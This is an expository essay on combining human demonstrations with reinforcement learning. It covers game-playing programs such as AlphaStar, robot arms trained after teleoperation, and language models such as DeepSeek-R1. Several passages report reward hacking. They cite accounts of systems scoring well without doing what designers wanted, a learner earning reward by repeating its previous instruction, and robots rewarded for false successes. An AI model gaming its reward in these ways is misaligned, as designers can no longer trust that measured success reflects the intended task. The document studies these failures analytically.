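On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, and the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, meant for beginners, is rated 418. A program that learned without human games was rated below that opponent.

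When human games supplied only the starting point, reinforcement learning raised the rating by just 84 points. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised it by another 380. The network trained to imitate humans could already play many strategies, but the program probably lost most of them once reinforcement learning began. The full version of AlphaStar, trained for 44 days, ranked above 99.8% of human players.

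Human games also kept the program from using some of its own abilities. AlphaStar could select any group of units anywhere on the map, and outside its camera view it could target locations more precisely than people can. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit either advantage, and they attribute this to what it had learned from people. The players in the recordings lacked these abilities and so could not demonstrate them, and the penalty discouraged AlphaStar from departing from what people did. This suited the researchers, who wanted a fair contest, but an engineer who wanted the strongest possible player might see it as a loss.

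### Why Go was easier to learn from scratch

The most obvious difference is the number of possible actions, about 250 in Go and $10^{26}$ in StarCraft. Random play is also more informative in Go. Even a game between two random players ends with a winner, decided by counting territory, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games. In StarCraft, a player loses only when all their buildings are destroyed, which random actions rarely cause.

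AlphaGo Zero also learned from a search. It had the rules and the full board as input, so it could compute the exact position that would follow from any series of moves. AlphaStar could not do this because some of its opponent's actions were hidden. It learned without any search, so it had no steady supply of moves better than its own to learn from.

Self-play is less reliable in StarCraft than in Go. AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly without a league of opponents, but in StarCraft strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. A program that always trains against its latest version can go round such a cycle without improving. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained AlphaStar in a league of almost 900 past and present versions, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. In one match-up, they counted about three million of these cycles among the players.

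The AlphaStar experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most, because StarCraft has all of them at once. Later research on other games helps separate them.

### Strategy games since AlphaStar

In Stratego, each player hides the identity of every piece, so the game has far more hidden information than most board games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduces Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego through self-play and searches during play. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Hidden information alone therefore no longer makes human games necessary for training.

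*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) is the closest recent test of the AlphaStar result. In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid in real time, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. The program started from random play and trained without human games or a league, and its only reward was for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

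Even so, it could not learn the full game directly. The two bases are at least 17 steps apart, and a random player almost never captures the other's base, so the program had too few wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore began with bases two to six steps apart and moved them further apart each time the program won at least 60% of its test games against a random opponent.

Like human games in the early training of AlphaStar, this made the first successes possible. It also required some human knowledge, but knowledge of what makes the game easy is much less likely to restrict the program's style than knowledge of how to play it. OpenAI Five, which reached a professional level in the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had also learned without human games, using rewards that people designed by hand for progress during the game.

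An earlier Generals.io program by Straka and Schmid had copied expert players before practising, and it only reached the top 25. The new program also had a much faster simulator and a different network, so the improvement doesn't show that copying experts hurt the earlier one. Generals.io is also a far smaller game than StarCraft, with at most $23\times23\times9=4{,}761$ possible actions per turn on the largest map. The remaining explanation for AlphaStar's dependence on human games is some combination of StarCraft's enormous number of actions and the rarity of early success. A well-designed series of easier games might have overcome the rarity of early success.

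Human data can still help when practice is limited. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained simulated drivers through self-play and anchored some of them to human driving, much as AlphaStar's penalty did with human play. With 100 maps to practise on, 30 minutes of human driving raised one of the main scores from 0.598 to 0.722, while three hours raised it only to 0.658. Drivers with no human data scored 0.868 when they had 1,000 maps, so more varied practice helped more than human data did.

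### Whether human data sets a ceiling

The 2017 article on AlphaGo Zero warned that expert data may limit how well a system trained on it can perform. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to AI in general. They argue that a system that only imitates people can become competent at many things but probably cannot become superhuman across many important tasks. New theorems and technologies are beyond what people currently understand, so human data does not contain them.

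Imitation can also pass on mistaken ways of thinking. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago. It might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and more data from the same period would not correct the mistake. To correct it, the agent would have to make predictions and compare them with what happens.

Silver and Sutton's strongest wording, an "impenetrable ceiling", refers to a slightly different case, systems whose reward is a person's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its consequences. Such systems cannot learn a strategy that the person fails to appreciate. If spectators had rated move 37 before the game continued, many would presumably have rated it poorly. Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from results, such as exam scores or measurements of a material's strength, and they accept that a small amount of human data may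 enable a great deal of independent learning.

Vinyals and colleagues trained the StarCraft program AlphaStar to imitate human players, then refined it on winning games by players rated above 6,200. With imitation alone, its average rating was about 3,700, far below the players it copied. After reinforcement learning, its ratings with the game's three races ranged from 5,835 to 6,275.

They do not support the broader claim that any use of human data holds a system at human level. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with human priors, and AlphaGo Master started from human games and then won 60 games in a row against top professionals. Silver and Sutton's own example from mathematics, a program called AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million more. (They also cite language models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples.)

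How much human data restricts a learner should depend on how it enters. In AlphaGo's search, the prior loses its influence as simulations accumulate. A permanent penalty does not fade in this way. In one common form of penalty, a program maximises its expected result $Q$ minus $\beta$ times its divergence from human play, and its best policy is then

$$\pi(a)\propto \pi_H(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_H(a)$ is the probability that a person would take the action. For an action with a human probability of 0.0001 to become as likely as one with 0.3, its $Q$ must be higher by $\beta\ln 3000$, or about $8\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.01 and $Q$ runs from −1 to 1, that is an improvement of four percentage points in the chance of winning. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it is 40 points, and the program will pass up many good ideas. An action that people never take stays at zero whatever its value. On this account,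 human data acts less like a ceiling than like a price for originality, which the designer sets.

Critics have mostly attacked the alternative that Silver and Sutton propose, learning from experience. In the blog post *Entry #3*, Sans accuses them of dismissing serious technical problems and using speculative language that could mislead people about AI progress. This is a fair worry about how widely learning from experience will work, but it does not weaken the argument about imitation. Silver and Sutton concede part of the worry, noting that earlier game-playing systems never moved from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems, which is why the field turned to human data.

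Dharna and colleagues conclude from 26 accounts by researchers that reward-driven systems can create new knowledge, and that the same process also finds ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted. These are selected anecdotes, so they show that both happen but not how often. This is hardly a problem in Go, where the program is rewarded for winning and winning is what the designers want. Where the reward captures only part of what people want, staying close to human behaviour may prevent some bad surprises as well as good ones.

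## Robot arms that practise after human teleoperation

A robot arm learning to plug a memory card into a computer will almost never succeed by taking random actions, much like a beginner at StarCraft. The arm can't make up for this with millions of attempts, because each one takes several seconds and someone may have to put the parts back afterwards.

Engineers usually start with *teleoperation*. A person steers the arm remotely, for example with a virtual-reality controller or a 3D mouse, while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. The engineers train a policy to imitate these recordings, and the robot then improves through reinforcement learning. The reward is often 1 for completing the task and 0 for anything else. In some systems, a person also watches the robot practise and takes over briefly when it goes wrong.

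Without this human help, the robot may not learn at all. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a system that trained real robot arms to assemble computer parts and furniture. When they removed both the demonstrations and the corrections, the system scored 0% on all three tasks they tested.

### Which states practice reaches

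During practice, the robot draws its actions from the cloned policy, so it spends its time in the states those actions lead to. A different way of doing the task usually takes several unusual actions in a row, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose that the robot would have to take $k$ unusual actions at a certain point in the task, each with probability $p$. The chance that it does so at least once in $N$ attempts is

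$$1-(1-p^k)^N$$

If a robot has a 1% chance of taking an unusual action when it is needed, then over 300 attempts it has a 95% chance of taking one such action at least once, a 3% chance of taking two in a row and a 0.03% chance of taking three in a row. Practising ten times as long raises the chance of three in a row only to 0.3%. Raising the probability of each action to 10% raises it to 26%, still with 300 attempts. A few demonstrations of the unusual movement could therefore achieve more than a great deal of practice, if someone thinks to give them.

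The calculation assumes that the robot draws each action separately. Many recent policies instead output a chunk of movement at once, and if one chunk contains the entire unusual movement, the robot needs only one unlikely draw. But these policies also learned from the demonstrations, so a chunk unlike any of them may be much rarer than one in a hundred.

Luo and colleagues mapped where the gripper went while an arm learned to insert a memory card. The places it visited gradually formed a funnel from the starting positions to the slot, concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections. This helps reliability because the robot repeatedly practises recovering from small errors along a route that works, but it presumably learns much less about other routes.

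### Copying only the actions that look better

An early version of the recipe kept copying the teacher during practice, but selectively. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, used virtual reality to record 100 demonstrations of a simulated arm stacking blocks. The demonstrators occasionally dropped a block. The learner kept an estimate $Q$ of the future reward of each action, and a penalty pulled its policy $\pi$ towards the demonstrated action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ only where that action had the higher estimate:

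$$L=\sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i)-a_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\,\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The penalty pulls the learner back towards the demonstrator, and this filter turns it off wherever the learner seems to have found something better.

The table shows the learners' best success rates. The last two rows use an easier reward, which counts the blocks in place.

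| Blocks in the tower | No demonstrations | Cloning only | Cloning, then practice | Practice with filtered copying | The same, with some starts from demonstrated states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 65% | 65% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 6 | – | – | – | 4% | 32% |

Practice did not improve a policy trained only by cloning demonstrations. Nair and colleagues explain that the value estimate was still untrained when practice began, so the first updates followed meaningless estimates and destroyed what the policy had learned.

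Starting some attempts from states in the middle of a demonstration helped with the tallest tower, although that comparison used one run of each method. Starting this way reduced success with shorter towers, and it needs a simulator that can put the blocks anywhere.

When the researchers removed the penalty for deviating from the demonstrator on the four-block task, the robot learned to add one block and then stop. Another block would have earned more reward, but placing it risked knocking over the tower. Copying the demonstrator led the robot to keep stacking despite this risk.

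The filter depends entirely on $Q$, which the robot is still learning. Suppose the demonstrated action is really worth 0.8 and the learner's own action 0.7, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The learner's action will then look better about 36% of the time, and the filter will wrongly discard the demonstrated action.

The errors also tend to make the learner's action look better than it is, because training steers the policy towards whichever action has the highest estimate. Suppose the learner can choose among ten alternatives that are all worth 0.6, with the same random errors. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.91 on average. The learner will usually prefer that action to the demonstrated one, even though the demonstrated one is better, and the filter will switch off imitation where it would help. Trying the action can correct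 the estimate, but this may take many attempts if the only reward comes at the end of a long task.

Nair and colleagues found that the filter sped up learning with three blocks but had mixed effects on longer tasks. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every result was worse with a filter of this kind than with a gradual reduction in copying. The paper suggests two causes, early errors in the value estimates and the filter's abrupt switching.

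A learner can also take account of how unsure it is. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, train several value estimates and use their disagreement to weight the copying:

$$w=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar Q_{\text{demo}}-\bar Q_{\text{own}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{demo}}^2+\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}}\right)$$

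Here $\bar Q$ is the average estimate for an action, $\sigma$ is the spread of the estimates, and $\Phi$ converts the result into the probability that the demonstrated action is better. With averages of 0.8 for the demonstrated action and 0.7 for the other, and spreads of 0.2, the weight is 0.64. If the learner mistakenly swaps the two averages, the weight is still 0.36, so the mistake weakens the good advice without removing it.

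On a two-block stacking task, the original filter succeeded 4.8% of the time. Averaging several estimates in the filter raised this to 14.4%, and the smooth weight raised it to 84%. A variant that also considers how much better the demonstrated action looks reached 92%. The demonstrations for this task always succeeded, so the filter mostly risked discarding good actions. The gains were much smaller on some other tasks, such as turning a pen in a robot hand, where success rose from 20.8% with the filter to 28.8% with the better variant. Nair and colleagues had reached 99% with two blocks using the original filter, so it can work well under other training conditions.

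Value estimates can distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones in some settings. *AWLS* (2026) mixed clean and noisy demonstrations in equal parts on four simulated tasks. On every task, the value estimates led the learner to weight clean actions 2.1 to 2.6 times as heavily as noisy ones. However, all these actions came from the recordings. Comparing a recorded action with one the learner has just generated is harder, because there may be no data on the new action.

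### What practice adds on real arms

HIL-SERL keeps 20 to 30 demonstrations in one store and the robot's own attempts in another, and draws half of its training data from each. It does not penalise the robot for departing from the demonstrations. An operator with a 3D mouse takes over when the robot gets stuck, and the system adds the correction to both stores. The operator intervenes often at the start and less as the robot improves.

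Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with a policy trained only to imitate. For most tasks, this policy had as many demonstrations, attempts and corrections as HIL-SERL. The last two tasks were unsuitable for corrections, so they trained it on 50 demonstrations for one and 200 for the other.

| Task | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
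|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks and 6 hours for the timing belt. Each of these success rates comes from 100 trials, so a robot with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The imitation column reports results for a separate comparison policy given similar human help, so it doesn't show how well the HIL-SERL robot performed before practice.

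The speed is easier to explain than the success rate. This kind of reinforcement learning gives less weight to later rewards, so it favours leaving out the operator's pauses and detours, whereas cloning trains a policy to copy them.

The trained robots could also recover from disturbances. When someone pulled the USB connector out of position, the robot let go and gripped it again. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the robot's own exploration. They may be right, but the operators had also spent hours showing the robot how to recover from problems, so it may have first learned some of these recoveries from their corrections.

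An experiment on three of the tasks tested how much the corrections mattered. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, HIL-SERL still flipped the object every time, but it inserted the memory card in only 48% of attempts and never assembled the dashboard. A method that pulled the policy towards 200 demonstrations throughout practice flipped the object in 72% of attempts, inserted the memory card in 8% and assembled the dashboard in 18%. Staying close to the teacher therefore hurt performance on the first two tasks and helped on the dashboard.

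HIL-SERL has since become a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses 20 demonstrations and live corrections on five tasks with a real arm, but shapes its value estimates around the actions people took. This should make the robot less likely to overrate untried actions, though presumably also slower to adopt a good one that no operator has used.

### Marking actions as good or bad

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe to much longer tasks, such as folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Their model, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many different robots.

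After each batch of practice, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. An action that brings success closer than expected gets the label "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". The robot model then trains on all the data with these labels as part of its input. During deployment, the engineers set the label to positive, so the model can learn from poor actions without being prompted to repeat them.

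Bayes' rule shows how far one round of this can change the policy:

$$\pi(a\mid\text{positive})=\pi(a)\,\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid a)}{P(\text{positive})}$$

Suppose 30% of the actions in some situation get a positive label. An action that always gets one becomes about 3.3 times as likely ($1/0.3$), so a probability of 1% rises to 3.3%. Further rounds can raise it again, although the old data slow this down. An action that never occurs in the data stays at zero unless the network generalises to it. Amin and colleagues accordingly describe their exploration as largely greedy, relying on randomness in the policy and on human interventions to find new solutions.

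Even so, practice helped. The final model completed more than twice as many espressos and difficult laundry items per hour as the same model had after copying demonstrations of the task, with about half the failure rate. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except the difficult laundry. On box assembly, output fell after the first round of practice, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

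To test whether practice could remove a single bad habit, the researchers laid out a T-shirt so that the robot often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without any corrections or new demonstrations, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. Before practice, the robot made this mistake often but evidently not always, so the labels could reinforce the attempts it got right. The habit would have been much harder to remove if the robot had never folded the shirt correctly.

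Corrections always get a positive label, even if the second network would have rated them poor. This is reasonable if operators always correct well, but Amin and colleagues point out that even experts cannot guarantee this, because taking over mid-task is disruptive. The learner therefore has to treat an operator's clumsy rescue as good behaviour, whereas Nair and colleagues' filter could reject a bad demonstration.

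Practice can partly replace demonstrations. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), a vision-language-action model copied ten demonstrations of each simulated task and succeeded 70% of the time. Practice raised its success rate to 93%, slightly above the 89% of a model that copied 100 demonstrations. The practised model's movements were also shorter. Training continued to include imitation during practice, and it collapsed on roughly half of the tasks when imitation was removed.

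### Pushing instead of picking up

SimpleVLA-RL, a system from 2025, is a clearer case of a robot going beyond its teachers. Its demonstrators always picked up the objects, but during practice the robot began pushing them instead. According to *CRL-VLA* (2026), SimpleVLA-RL also greatly improved planning over long tasks when demonstrations were scarce.

The robot learned with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, they all score the same and the robot learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 2% and groups of eight, only about 15% of groups contain a success. The cloned policy therefore has to succeed occasionally before practice can improve it much, but a successful attempt need not look like a demonstration. If the reward depends only on where the object ends up,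 pushing it there gets the same reward as lifting it.

Pushing is also fairly close to the demonstrations. The arm still approaches the object and moves towards the target, and mainly leaves out the grip and the lift. By the earlier calculation, this probably takes a short run of unusual actions. The learner would be much less likely to find a strategy that needed a different approach from the start.

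Whether pushing is an improvement depends on why the demonstrators lifted the objects. If they lifted them out of habit, the robot has found a simpler method. If they wanted to avoid scratching the table or tipping over a full cup, the reward omits a concern that the demonstrations reflected.

### Demonstrations from language models

Because human teachers are expensive, some researchers now use language models instead. In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to steer a simulated arm that arranges blocks on a table. The model reasons in words, then sends a short instruction, such as to move a block left, to a separate policy that controls the arm. Its teacher was a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which often failed at the tasks.

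The small model first learned to copy the teacher's reasoning and instructions from both successful and failed attempts. It then trained with reinforcement learning on recordings of successful attempts only. At each recorded moment it proposed an instruction, and another model rewarded it if the instruction matched the teacher's intent. The arm did not move during this stage, so the reward measured agreement with the teacher, not success at the task.

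| Task | Before training | After copying | After copying and reinforcement learning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V shape | 21.1% | 33.3% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| Line | 8.8% | 22.9% | 32.4% | 51.0% |
| Diagonal line (not in training) | 34.6% | 37.8% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Rectangle (not in training) | 1.8% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 9.4% |

The learner outperformed its teacher on the V shape, perhaps because the second stage rewarded it for matching only the teacher's successful attempts. On the diagonal line, it started out better than the teacher but ended up only about as good. Wu and colleagues found that the teacher and learner preferred different kinds of instructions for this task, and that training moved the learner towards the teacher's less effective kind. Reinforcement learning without the copying stage lowered the learner's success rate further, to 26.3%. Practice passed on the teacher's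 habits here because the learner was rewarded for resembling the teacher. It can free a learner from those habits only if the reward comes from the task.

The teacher often gave the same instruction several times in a row, and in early runs before the main experiments, the learner learned to earn reward by repeating the previous instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore removed the repeated steps from the recordings used for reinforcement learning. For rectangles, reinforcement learning also worked better without the copying stage, reaching 12.0%, twice the full method's result.

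Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, asked what a learner should take from a flawed teacher. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a program that solves a small grid world, where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. To make the teacher flawed, they then replaced one or two of the program's skills with random actions.

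One learner trained on the values of the program's own actions, so at first it tended to repeat them. Its score started high but fell to almost zero between 500,000 and one million steps. By two million steps it had recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 in the tests with one damaged skill, where the damaged programs themselves scored between about 0.2 and 0.88. The collapse resembles what happened to Nair and colleagues' cloned policy, since practice overwrote the copied behaviour before the learner had anything better.

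Another learner estimated only how promising each *state* was, based on how well a copy of the program did from there, and started with no preference among actions:

$$Q(o,a)=V(o)\quad\text{for every action }a$$

Here $o$ is what the agent sees and $V(o)$ is the estimated value of being there. This learner began near zero but reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps in most tests with one damaged skill. Even a program that wanders while looking for the box shows that an open door is better than a locked one, and this holds however the agent gets through the door.

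The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring the teacher's actions, though. The learner that estimated states also trained on failed attempts, which the other discarded, and calculated its values from whole attempts. Both learners still took some of the program's advice while exploring, and a learner with no advice stayed near zero. It is still unclear whether the approach would work on a robot arm, with continuous movements and camera images.

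### False successes in learned simulators

Practice on a real arm is slow and can break things, so one alternative is to practise in a learned simulator, as Schaal's pendulum learner did. A teacher's mistakes are useful data for such a simulator, but modern recordings often contain few of them. Nair and colleagues rejected more than half of their stacking demonstrations because the tower fell when the demonstrator released a block. Rejecting these did not hurt their robot's learning, because it practised in a simulator with programmed physics. A learned simulator trained on the remaining recordings would have had very few examples of falling towers.

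Suppose a simulator learns from 1,000 recorded grasps, of which 980 succeeded. If it predicts that every grasp will succeed, it is wrong on only 2% of the recordings, so training does little to teach it how the fingers must be placed. A robot whose real grasps succeed 40% of the time then practises in this simulator. The simulator predicts success every time, so 60% of the attempts are *false successes*, failures that are rewarded as successes. The robot can't learn to grasp better, because good and bad grasps get the same reward. If faster attempts get more reward, it will even learn to grasp carelessly.

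If the data also includes 200 failed grasps, a simulator that always predicts success will be wrong 18% of the time. It could reduce this error by learning what distinguishes a good grasp from a bad one. The robot's own trials are a particularly useful source of failures because they contain the mistakes this robot makes, while staged failures may be of a different kind. The policy will also make new mistakes as it changes, so one batch of trials is unlikely to be enough.

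A program that judges whether an attempt succeeded can make the same error, even if the physical world supplies everything else. HIL-SERL gets its reward from a classifier that looks at camera images. Luo and colleagues typically trained it on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, and it was usually more than 95% accurate. The share of rewards that are false also depends on how often the robot succeeds. If the classifier is right 95% of the time about both successes and failures, and 5% of attempts succeed, half of the rewards are false. Once half of the attempts succeed, only 5% of the rewards are false.

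False rewards are therefore most common early in practice, when the robot has the least experience to offset them. They are also unlikely to stay random. If the classifier mistakes a card resting at a certain angle for an inserted one, the robot earns reward for leaving it there and will do so more often. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of images would not reveal this. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples of such mistakes.

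A helpful operator can cause a similar error. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the learner overestimate the value of its situation. If the operator always rescues a badly held connector, success follows the bad grip in the recordings. The robot then has little reason to avoid that grip, and it can correct its overestimate only when it has to finish the task alone.

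## Language models taught by worked solutions before reinforcement learning

A camera-based judge can wrongly classify a badly seated memory card as inserted. Rewards are more reliable when a program can check the result exactly, as with a maths problem that has a known answer or code that has to pass tests. Developers train language models on such problems much as the robot engineers train robots. The model first learns to reproduce worked solutions written by people or stronger models, then practises on problems whose answers a program checks.

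A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning with tokens as the actions. For a problem $x$ with the worked solution $y_1,\dots,y_T$, training lowers

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each next token of the solution. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and typically earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

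### Why a method the model never tries earns nothing

Many of these models learn with GRPO, the method behind the robot that took to pushing objects, which reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. In a group of solutions to one problem, solution $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one solution in a group of 16 is correct, it scores about 3.9 and each of the others scores about −0.26. As with the robot, the model learns nothing from a group with no correct solutions.

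Suppose a model uses an unusual method once in 10,000 attempts, and the method always works. In groups of 16 attempts, about 1.6 groups in every 1,000 contain it. Meanwhile, training reinforces whatever else succeeds, and because the probabilities of all methods add up to 1, the unusual method tends to become even rarer.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this with demonstrators whose habits they controlled exactly. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games, in which a player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. A key opens the chest 80% of the time, unless the lock has changed, in which case only a hammer works. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after $k$ failures with the key is

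$$\pi(k)=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.2^k}$$

The probability $\pi$ is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one move left, the key works with probability $0.8\,(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds 0.44, which happens after two failures.

Two scripted players produced the games. One switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$, while the other kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. By changing the mix of players, the researchers could vary how often the switch after two failures appeared in the games, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000.

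Nine of ten training runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared once in 23 decisions, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared once in 232 decisions or less often. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning also reduced the small probability the model had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half.

What predicted success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. If attempt after attempt at problem $i$ has a chance $q_i$ of doing this, and each group has $N$ attempts, that number is

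$$\sum_i \big[1-(1-q_i)^N\big]$$

with one term for every group in the run. Half of the runs learned to switch when this came to about 35, one in ten at about 10, and nine in ten at about 80. A second winner in the same group adds little. With the same 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned with groups of 4, but only one of ten with groups of 256. Groups that large leave room for just 400 problems, and since locks rarely change, the hammer can win in only about 20 of them.

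More practice could make up for the rarity. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared once in 232 decisions. For a switch ten times rarer, the formula predicts that half the runs would need about 40 times the original number of attempts.

The models also generalised, with most runs learning to switch for all nine tested obstacles or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during practice, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned a general habit of switching after failures, because switching had succeeded often enough on other obstacles. A model may therefore learn to do something it has never tried if the same habit earns reward elsewhere. The threshold of 35 is specific to these games and to models far smaller than the ones people use.

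### One try and a hundred tries

To find out what a model can do at least occasionally, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easier and harder problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the easier ones 30% of the time and the harder ones 2% of the time. Afterwards, it solves the easier ones 80% of the time and the harder ones 0.1% of the time. Its average results would be as follows.

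| Attempts per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

The trained model does much better than the untrained one with one attempt, but much worse with 100. Most users want one good answer, so they would prefer the trained model. Someone with a reliable checker and plenty of computing power might prefer the untrained one.

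In practice, researchers don't know $p$. They collect $n$ solutions to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ solutions picked from the $n$ are all wrong.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without initial examples

The company DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning both with and without worked examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, suspected that human solutions might restrict exploration, partly because people often leave out the steps where they check or reconsider their work. They therefore trained a model, R1-Zero, without fine-tuning it on examples. They told it only to write its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following that format.

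On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer and more often included checks and alternative approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

The researchers first fine-tuned R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it again on data that also covered tasks such as writing, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

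| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | After first practice | After more examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
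| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and giving answers that people would like, and better at programming. It did worse on the Chinese maths competition and the science questions. The two were about equal on AIME, differing by little more than half a problem out of 30.

These results fit the suspicion that examples restrict exploration, but they don't establish it, because R1 was also rewarded for keeping its reasoning in one language. That reward slightly lowered performance in a separate test. Even the two closest models, R1-Zero and R1 after its first round of reinforcement learning, differ in both this reward and their examples.

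R1-Zero also started with more knowledge than AlphaGo Zero, which began from random play. Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's base model, the model before reinforcement learning, was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore been trained on many demonstrations, though nobody had selected them to serve as demonstrations.

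### Wrong solutions with useful habits

A few months after R1, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* why some models gain much more from reinforcement learning than others. They used Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with $(30-25+3)\times4$. Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started out similarly poor at the game. After identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

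Before practice, Qwen already showed the useful habits of checking its results and backtracking, which means giving up on an approach and trying another. Llama rarely did either. The researchers also looked for two other habits, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target.

They then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of solutions that contained these habits, written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After training on examples of backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened the useful ones, checking and backtracking, while the other two faded.

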